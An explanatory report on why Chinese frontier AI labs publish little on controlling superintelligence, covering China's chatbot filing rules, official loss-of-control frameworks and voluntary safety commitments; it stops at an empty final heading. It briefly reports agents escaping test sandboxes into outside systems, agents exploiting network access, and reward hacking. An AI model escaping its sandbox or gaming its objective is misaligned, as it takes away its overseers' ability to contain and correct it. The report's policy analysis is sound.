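# Why Chinese frontier AI labs say little publicly about superintelligence safety

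## What the labs are silent about, and the explanations on offer

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are Chinese companies that build large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their best models compete with those of the leading American developers, and executives at all four have said they are working towards AI that matches or exceeds a person's general abilities. American developers with the same aim have published at least something about how they would keep such a system under control. No such plan from any of the four is publicly known.

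Outsiders interpret that gap in opposite ways. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two AI governance researchers, complain in The Wire China that American policymakers hear there is little discussion of risk in China. The two researchers think the country is taking meaningful steps on safety. In a 2025 essay for the China Media Project, Alex Colville warns Western readers that Chinese companies may mean something different by "AI safety" than they do.

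The Chinese government discusses these risks publicly, so the subject is not taboo. In September 2026 it issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in which officials warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control, according to an opinion piece in The Korea Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American developer Anthropic describe. But Beijing has also dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering", which might make a company hesitate to repeat them.

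### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that it most commonly means the point at which AI systems match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field; Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, adds the ability to keep improving itself. The Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) is ambiguous, as Chan (2026) explains in *Does China care about AGI?* In official documents it seems to mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to software for a single task, while company founders generally mean what Americans mean by AGI. A city government that promotes "AGI" may therefore not be referring to human-level AI.

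Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In July 2026 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could still shut those agents down, so the incident doesn't meet the definition, but it involved one of the steps that loss of control would probably require.

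A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer names severe risks, sets the thresholds at which they become unacceptable, and states what it will do when a model comes near them. It goes further than a test report, which need not commit the developer to any action if a later result is bad.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights, the parameters that determine a model's output, anyone may download, use and modify. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so it has to do most of what it plans to do about a dangerous model before release.

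### The four companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had founded with two classmates. Liang still owns 67.4% of DeepSeek, which was valued at about US$86 billion in its latest fundraising, according to The Straits Times, *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeated his commitment to AGI to investors this year. In October 2026, the company updated its main line of models with V4.1-Flash-1017. The model scored 77.0 on a set of software tasks, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to DeepSeek's own tests, reported by the state-run Global Times in *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*.

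Alibaba is a listed e-commerce and cloud group, and AI is one of its several businesses. Its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. In November 2026 it launched the flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, but promised smaller open versions later, according to The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin's Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Investors recently valued it at about US$50 billion, and it may list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters, and the company gave a date for releasing the weights when it announced the model, as Mint reported in *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

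Zhipu, which does business abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and its market value reached HK$185 billion (about US$24 billion) on 1 December, according to the German investor page *Z.AI Aktie* (2026). It announced GLM-5.4 in late November and plans to release the weights after finishing its safety measures, the Japanese site Mynavi News reported in *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026). Zhipu's backers include state bodies and Alibaba, which has also invested in Moonshot, so the four labs are not fully independent cases.

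### One word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The sentence 企业必须保障人工智能安全, "companies must ensure AI *anquan*", can therefore mean that companies must prevent their AI from doing unintended harm (safety), or that they must protect AI from attackers and the state from those who would use AI against it (security). The grammar doesn't show which meaning is intended. When 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used "AI safety and security".

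The second meaning includes a narrower one, content security, which means preventing a model from producing text or images that Chinese law or political rules forbid. Colville's essay describes a 2025 national standard that lists 31 main *anquan* risks for generative AI. Violations of "core socialist values" are at the top, and some of the risks are familiar abroad. An engineer in Beijing who works full-time on *anquan* may be working on jailbreaks, data leaks or questions about Taiwan, and a foreign reader can't tell which from the job title.

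### Four things that silence can mean

People who call a lab silent seldom specify which of four things they mean: it does no safety work, it does safety work but publishes none of it, it publishes only on risks other than loss of control, or it publishes on loss of control in places where foreigners do not look. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

The broadest count so far of published safety results comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including these four, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and for only nine at or before launch, as The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm counted only specific results for a named model, not general assurances that a model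 had undergone safety training. It acknowledged that companies could have run tests privately, so the count doesn't distinguish labs that did no testing from those that didn't publish their results. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers. Counting releases gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, which probably makes a prolific lab such as Alibaba look worse than a count of its main models would.

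Moonshot and Alibaba do work on another risk, which is that people will misuse their models. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Alibaba filtered offensive cyber material out of the training data for Qwen4-Max and added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. These measures do little about a model that resists correction by its owners, although a model that is worse at hacking would presumably also be worse at escaping their control.

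The line between what the labs discuss and what they leave out is not always clear. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, found accounts in the labs' technical papers of agents that exploited network access or crashed internal infrastructure. In one of the papers, Alibaba's Qwen team discusses reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task, and concludes that sustained training towards an imperfect objective makes it inevitable. This is close to the central issue in the control problem, but it appears as an engineering difficulty in a paper on coding agents, so a search limited to documents with "safety" in the title will miss it.

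Colville gives a small example of how a lab's disclosures can move somewhere few foreigners would think to check. Zhipu kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It then took the list down, and its website now refers readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. The example involves cybersecurity findings, however, rather than a plan for controlling superintelligence.

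### Six explanations

The first possible explanation is that state rules take the place of company policy. A company that offers a public chatbot in China must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content, and the filing requires a safety assessment. Companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. A company already bound by these rules may see no reason to write its own. If so, it should do what the rules require and no more. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules cover applications and their effects on users, and they place no duty on a developer because its model has become more capable.

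Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect the weaker cyber skills of recent Chinese models with an October 2026 proposal to ban exports of certain offensive AI tools. But the proposal came out only about a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is too little time to clean a training set and retrain a model of that size. Moonshot must have started before the proposal, perhaps in response to earlier signals from the government, or perhaps on its own initiative.

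The labs' silence may also come from how they understand the word "safety." If people in the labs take it to mean content security, they may believe that they already publish on safety, or that passing the regulator's tests is enough. Colville notes that ten of the 17 companies behind the 2024 pledge contributed to the standard that lists the 31 risks, and infers that the standard shows how they understood the pledge. This evidence is only suggestive, since a company can help write a censorship standard and still worry about a model escaping.

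Companies may also keep a low profile on purpose. Meinhardt and colleagues write that government attention can both help and hurt a company, and mention the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020 and reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives. Under those conditions, a company that announces its product might escape human control takes an obvious risk for little benefit. But if companies are being cautious in this way, they should keep a low profile in everything they do, not only on safety.

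A more charitable explanation is that the disclosures exist but appear in Chinese venues: domestic standards documents, industry bodies, state databases, and talks in Chinese. This is the easiest of the six explanations to check, because a patient reader of Chinese could do it without access to confidential information.

Alternatively, few people in China's labs may believe that AI could cause human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Chan observes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that Chinese executives who talk about AGI do not give the very short timelines of their American counterparts. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the electronics company Huawei, has wondered aloud whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the type of risk that Americans debate. Most of this evidence is about officials and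 executives, and it is harder to find out what the researchers who train the models think.

The last explanation is that the labs have no plan. Outsiders cannot prove this, but they can check where a plan would probably appear, such as in a stock market prospectus, which has to describe the company's risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus raised existential dangers. Zhipu has already listed, and Moonshot and DeepSeek are preparing to. A prospectus that didn't mention the subject would still be weak evidence that a lab has no plan, because lawyers write risk disclosures with lawsuits in mind.

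Several of these explanations can be true together, and the mix may differ from one lab to the next. For example, a shortage of people who worry about extinction would readily explain why a lab has no plan. The low-profile and Chinese-venue explanations apply only if there is something to keep quiet about or to find, so evidence that a lab has no plan would weaken both for that lab.

| Explanation | An observation it predicts | An observation that would count against it |
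|---|---|---|
| State rules take the place of company policy | Labs add safety measures when regulators add a duty | A lab adopts a safety policy for a risk that no Chinese rule covers |
| Safety means content security | The tests that labs publish deal mainly with forbidden text | Labs publish tests for deception or escape under the heading of *anquan* |
| Companies keep a low profile | A lab that is quiet on safety is quiet on strategy and staff too | A lab talks freely about its aims and leaves out only safety |
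| Disclosures appear in Chinese venues | A search in Chinese finds thresholds or results missing in English | The Chinese search finds no more than the English one |
| Few people hold existential-risk views | Staff who speak privately treat loss of control as remote | Staff voice serious worry in private while their employer publishes nothing |
| The labs have no plan | Insiders and listing documents mention no thresholds and nobody in charge of the problem | An internal plan, or a credible account of one, comes to light |

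## The filing system for chatbots: state rules in place of company policy

China's rules for chatbots are public and unusually precise, so one can check how much of a company's own safety policy they could replace. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. According to *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the measures require providers to assess and file any system that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This presumably includes almost any chatbot open to the public.

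Filing is closer to a licence than the name suggests. In its latest notice on filing, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC reminds companies that an app must show users which filed model it runs on and the filing number. Under the technical rules of 2024, any company building on someone else's model also had to choose one already on the register.

### One chatbot's route to the public

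A Beijing start-up that trains a new language model has to file it to offer it to the public as a chatbot. If the company rented a model already on the register, it would only need to register its app with the local office of the CAC.

A lab's engineers would work from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The committee behind it, TC260, writes China's technical rules for cybersecurity and AI safety. About forty organisations, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, helped draft the standard. It keeps most of the numbers from TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu helped draft. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either document.

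Before collecting training data, the company takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, and cannot use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collecting the data, applies the same limit, and filters whatever it keeps. For the assessment, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% of the items must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be clean.

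The company then writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test its own model. The questions must cover all 31 risks on the standard's list, and the company must add new ones at least once a month. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and human graders must find at least 90% of the answers free of every listed risk. Software also grades the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and the same 90% threshold applies.

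Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones, so a cautious company can't simply make it refuse every question on these subjects.

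Under the 2024 document, the company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It had to mark each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable, attach its evidence, and submit the report with its filing. If it did the assessment itself, three senior people had to sign: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of checking its legality. The 2025 standard omits the signature requirement, so current practice may differ.

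A company applies to the local office of the CAC, and the national CAC completes the filing and publishes the result. Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026, according to *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), on the Beijing news site Qianlong. Neither of the TC260 texts explains how officials examine the report between application and filing, or on what grounds they could reject a company that had passed its own tests.

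If the filing succeeds, the chatbot joins a list that had reached 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps and functions that use models already on the list had registered locally. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, put the number of filed services at 748 at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore added 497 in ten months, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025. ABC Color points out that the number of filed services is not the number of models or companies.

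After launch, the company must also suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. It needs staff to monitor the quality and safety of the answers and a procedure for repeating the assessment after an important update.

### What the 31 risks cover

The risk list determines what "safe" means in these tests. It has five categories, and the standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

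| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
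| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Content security in the narrow sense accounts for the eight risks under "core socialist values", about a quarter of the list. Foreign developers also try to block some of these, such as the promotion of terrorism. But the tests give political content and discrimination more weight than the number of risks suggests. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on these two categories. The questions that a model should refuse and the company's mandatory library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords need only cover the same two.

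None of the 31 risks concerns loss of control. Nearly all are faults in the text or images a model produces. The list would not cover a model that deceived its testers, copied itself to another server or worked around an instruction to stop, as long as its language was acceptable.

A few provisions elsewhere in the standard come closer to superintelligence safety. Companies have to inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), prepare emergency measures, and keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users. Separating the computers might make it somewhat harder for a model to escape, but the standard's stated reason is to prevent data leaks and improper access.

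The 2024 document mentioned the subject in a single sentence, which told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The same sentence mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But it was in chapter 4, on general provisions, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could submit a complete report without mentioning self-replication.

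The 2025 standard dropped the sentence. By then TC260 had published a separate governance framework that discussed loss of control, and the drafters may have thought the subject belonged there. But companies need the standard, not the framework, for filing. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu helped to draft the 2024 document that contained the sentence, so somebody at each company had presumably come across the idea of self-replicating AI by February of that year. That makes it harder to attribute their silence to a belief that *anquan* covers only forbidden content.

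### Official attention to loss of control

Outside the filing system, officials have become steadily more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times traces this concern to the first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework said it could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, replicated itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before the AI began to seek power, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

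TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee's preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) links the self-accelerating trend mentioned earlier to recursive self-improvement, in which each round of progress speeds up the next. The framework keeps the principle about loss of control and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which fills nearly a fifth of the Chinese text. It also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, so it is not a call to slow down.

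Some warnings have been more concrete. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside them, according to a different version of the same Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Her description closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done in July. Two weeks later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) on the Indian news site ETV Bharat. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should always remain under human control.

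The state's own testers have moved more slowly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included items on an AI's "appeal for power" and its "inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, noticed that later updates covered much less. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. A 2025 CAICT report on AI governance lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models, but the only safety benchmark results Ding found in it were also about hallucination.

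In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark, with a new category for frontier safety that includes self-awareness, deception and loss of control. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the governance research group Concordia AI, calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. It also notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and that the first results dealt with agents on phones and other devices. CAICT's choice of tests suggests that it takes loss of control seriously enough to list but prioritizes several more ordinary problems.

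TC260's plans suggest a similar order. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called at its first meeting for work on frontier risks before they arrive. The committee's priorities for the year, published a few days later, were the grading of AI applications, a way to assess companies' security capabilities, services that imitate people, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents could well touch on loss of control, but none of the six priorities mentions it.

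### Which texts bind companies

China's AI documents vary greatly in legal force, and those with the most material on loss of control are mostly not binding on companies.

| Text | Does it bind companies? | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | Assessment and filing of public services |
| TC260 requirements (2024) | In effect, through the filing report | One sentence on deception, self-replication and self-modification, outside the assessed chapters |
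| National standard (2025) | Formally recommended, but written to support filing | Nothing on loss of control |
| Governance Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 (2024 to 2026) | No | Loss-of-control scenarios, and from version 2.0 a principle of preventing it |
| CAICT's second benchmark (2026) | No | Loss of control as one of several frontier tests |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Apparently, in general terms | Duty to improve the detection and blocking of improper behaviour by agents |
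| Standard on agent safety | Not yet: officials are drafting it as a mandatory standard | Safety of AI agents |
| General AI law | Not yet | Scholars propose duties on extreme risks |

A commercial catalogue of Chinese standards (2025) classes the filing standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as "recommended", which would normally mean that companies may disregard it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing. *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from the law publication Conventus Law, describes a similar relationship for a draft of the 2024 rules: the Interim Measures govern services directly, and the technical requirements fill in the practical details. A company that wants its filing accepted would be unwise to treat the pass marks as optional. How strictly officials hold companies to the rest is less clear. Georgetown University's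 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

The policy on agents comes closest to a binding rule on loss of control. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it in May 2026. According to The Standard, it names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Users keep the final say over decisions. This is a real duty, and it covers what an AI does as well as what it says. But a duty to improve is hard to breach, and "operational" loss of control seems to mean an agent that misbehaves during a task, such as by deleting the wrong files, more than a system that nobody can shut down.

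### Why a company might leave safety policy to the state

A lab's chatbot has to pass the CAC's assessment whether or not the lab has its own safety policy. The assessment gives no credit for a plan that deals with risks outside its list, so writing one brings the lab almost no benefit in China. It also takes researchers, computing power and management time that the lab could spend on its next model.

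Publishing the plan also carries risks. Once a company has announced a threshold, officials, customers and journalists can hold it to that threshold when a later model crosses it. If the company describes a danger that the regulator has not listed, the regulator may ask why it is building something dangerous. If the state later writes its own rule, the company's version may turn out to have been too lax, which is embarrassing, or too strict, which will have cost it money. A cautious executive would wait for the rule and then comply with it. On this view, a well-advised company in a regulated industry would be expected to stay silent, so its silence is weak evidence of how worried anyone there is.

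The best evidence that labs think this way comes from a visit to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects several China specialists' impressions for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the part on safety, found that frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although it was gaining attention at some safety institutions. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

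Graylin relied on private conversations with unnamed people, and he doesn't say how many of them worked at labs or at which ones. Several argued that if Americans cared about safety, they would let China buy more chips, because labs short of computing power will cut corners on testing. That may be partly true, but someone who just wanted more chips would make the same argument. Still, his finding fits the documents well. If regulators mostly test content, and companies mostly work on what regulators test, then a company's safety staff will spend most of their time on content.

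However, the finding doesn't explain why the labs do only what the rules require. A lab would behave this way if its leaders thought loss of control was science fiction, or if they were privately alarmed but afraid to say so.

### What filing leaves uncovered

The argument that state rules replace company policy works best for risks that the state regulates. A Chinese lab has little reason to publish a policy on hate speech when it has already tested its model against nine kinds of discrimination for the CAC. But no state rule covers loss of control in comparable detail. If regulation had replaced company policy for this risk, labs would have filed something like the missing plan with the regulator, and the filing standard doesn't require one.

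A plan for controlling superintelligence would have to deal with matters that the filing tests barely cover, including the period before launch and what to do when a model becomes more capable. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, so a company that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally, perhaps to help design the next one, has nothing to file. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in a test environment, with no members of the public involved. The pass marks are the same for a simple customer-service bot and the most powerful model in the country, and no test result would require a company to pause training.

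The tests are also a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has tools and a goal. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, which a bank of 2,000 questions about forbidden content could not have predicted. It is also unclear whether filing covers a model whose weights anyone can download, once other people are running it on their own computers outside China. The standard sets requirements for security updates to models that run on phones and other devices, but these depend on the provider still being able to reach the device.

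A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The rules may not replace a plan for superintelligence, but they can shape what a company regards as its job. A lab that must pass the CAC's tests will hire people who know how to pass them, and those people will build question banks and keyword lists. A proposal to study self-replicating models would then have to compete for money with work the company needs to operate, so the lab could end up without a control plan even if nobody decided against one.

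Even the weaker version does not easily explain some of what the labs do. For example, Moonshot and Alibaba filtered cyber material out of their training data, though nothing on the list of 31 risks required it. If they were anticipating a new rule, the argument still holds in a looser form, in which labs act on regulation they expect as well as regulation that exists.

The CAC is also an active regulator. By July 2026, in the first phase of one of its campaigns against the misuse of AI, it had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the digest *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree. With that reach, it could presumably have demanded control plans from the handful of companies that train frontier models. So far it appears to have policed what models output and taken a hands-off approach to their capabilities,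 and labs that follow its lead would do much the same.

### Duties that may come next

If the labs are waiting for the state, new rules should change their behaviour, and several are on the way. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says the mandatory standard on agent safety would be the first of its kind in the world. A general AI law might go further. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up work on one, although AI Safety in China had cautioned that spring that nobody could tell whether or when such a law would appear.

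Two groups of legal scholars want the law to address extreme risks, partly through emergency planning. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has outlined a fourth version of its model AI law. Throughout a foundation model's life, its developer would have to monitor and assess it, take technical measures against catastrophes that begin with a loss of control or cascading failures, and provide for early warning and emergency response. The other group, around the China University of Political Science and Law, proposes frontier safety standards, emergency procedures, and rules on who is responsible for an extreme event.

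The approach is attractive in practice because even an official with no opinion about superintelligence can see the point of knowing whom to call and what to switch off in an emergency, as with a chemical plant. To comply, a lab would have to decide which warning signs count as an emergency and who has the authority to act on them. Those decisions would make up a good part of a frontier safety framework. But a plan written for the authorities doesn't have to be public, so if the proposals became law, China's labs could end up with much better plans and still say as little publicly as they do now.

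Export controls would affect the labs differently. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter controls on advanced AI models, after meeting with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. Yet the lab leaders Graylin met that month said they felt no government pressure to close their models. He saw three possible explanations: the labs had not heard of the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction under discussion was narrower than the reports implied. The proposal that emerged in October would ban the export of certain offensive AI tools. This gives some support to the third explanation but does not rule out broader controls later.

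Such a rule would depend on what a model can do, which the filing tests do not measure. It would give labs a strong reason to find out how good their models are at hacking, and a reason to keep the results private. Graylin reports that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese labs because text chatbots earn little at home. A lab that published evidence of a dangerous capability would give officials grounds to stop it from selling the model abroad.

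## The December 2024 commitments and where they were reported

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six voluntary AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with CAICT, organised the commitments, which have no binding enforcement. One of them was to tell the public how the companies manage safety. If the labs did so in Chinese, on websites that few foreigners read, language would explain part of their apparent silence.

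DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed the December 2024 commitments. The other 14 original signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, MiniMax, 01.AI, the security company 360, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot did not sign, although other start-ups did, including MiniMax and 01.AI. Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in a report dated January 2026, so Moonshot had evidently not joined by then.

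An unofficial English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) translates DeepSeek's Chinese name literally as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI's as "Zero One Everything". Someone who searched that copy for "DeepSeek" could wrongly conclude that the company hadn't signed.

### The six commitments

The first commitment is about organisation. Each company promises to name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, manage risks from development through to deployment, and take appropriate precautions when it releases a model openly. It also promises to define "safety risk baselines", the closest thing to a threshold in the text. In the English version these should be "realistic", while in the Chinese they should suit practical needs (符合实际需求). Neither version specifies which risks the baselines must cover. A company could set baselines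 for errors in medical advice and leaks of personal data without considering what it would do about a model that resisted being shut down.

Under the second commitment, specialist red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Tests of decision-making could include whether a model deceives its supervisors, but the text does not require companies to check for that.

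The third and fourth commitments are mostly ordinary cybersecurity. Companies promise to detect data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data), encrypt operational data and control access to users' files. They also promise to run regular penetration tests on their hardware and software, and to prepare an emergency procedure with clear responsibilities. These measures would help somewhat against a model that tried to break out of its developer's systems, because it would probably exploit the same weaknesses as a human intruder.

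The fifth commitment, on transparency, is the most relevant to the labs' silence. Signatories promise to disclose their safety governance measures proactively, describe what their models can and cannot do, and warn the public of potential risks in model documentation or service agreements. This arguably requires a lab to disclose any plan it has for controlling superintelligence, but a lab without a plan would have nothing to disclose and could still comply in full.

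Finally, the companies promise to research frontier safety and share the findings publicly. The 2024 text mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body). The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the only wording in the six commitments that points towards loss of control.

### What Seoul adds

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists companies that signed later,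 up to February 2025, and Concordia AI counts three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still hadn't signed in November 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The two texts differ most on three points. The law firm Freshfields summarised the Seoul side of the comparison.

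| Point | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and steps for staying below them | Each company sets "safety risk baselines" of its own choosing |
| Promise not to deploy | No development or deployment of a model if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds | None |
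| Duty to publish a framework | Yes, with details of the thresholds due before the French summit in early 2025 | None, though companies promise to disclose their governance measures |

The most important of these differences is that the Chinese signatories did not promise to withhold a model if testing shows it is too dangerous. A company that makes this promise must at least decide which results would stop a release. Without it, a signatory can test a model thoroughly, report alarming results and release it anyway without breaking any of the six commitments.

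The Chinese text is stricter in other respects. Singer notes that its requirements on data and infrastructure security are more comprehensive, and that it has a specific line on open-source releases. That line suits companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release open-weight models.

Signing the Seoul commitments has not guaranteed compliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls compliance patchy worldwide and finds that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises, although the Future of Life Institute's table credited Zhipu with a published framework. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades AI companies on safety, reported that the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. The American companies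 still publish frameworks and the Chinese ones mostly don't, but the two groups differ less than they did in 2024 in what they have firmly promised not to build.

Lack of awareness probably doesn't explain why so few Chinese companies signed the Seoul text. Singer says its creators approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he cautions that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. He doesn't name them, but some people in the Chinese industry must have known by spring 2024 that foreign developers were being asked to publish thresholds.

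### Singer's and Colville's readings

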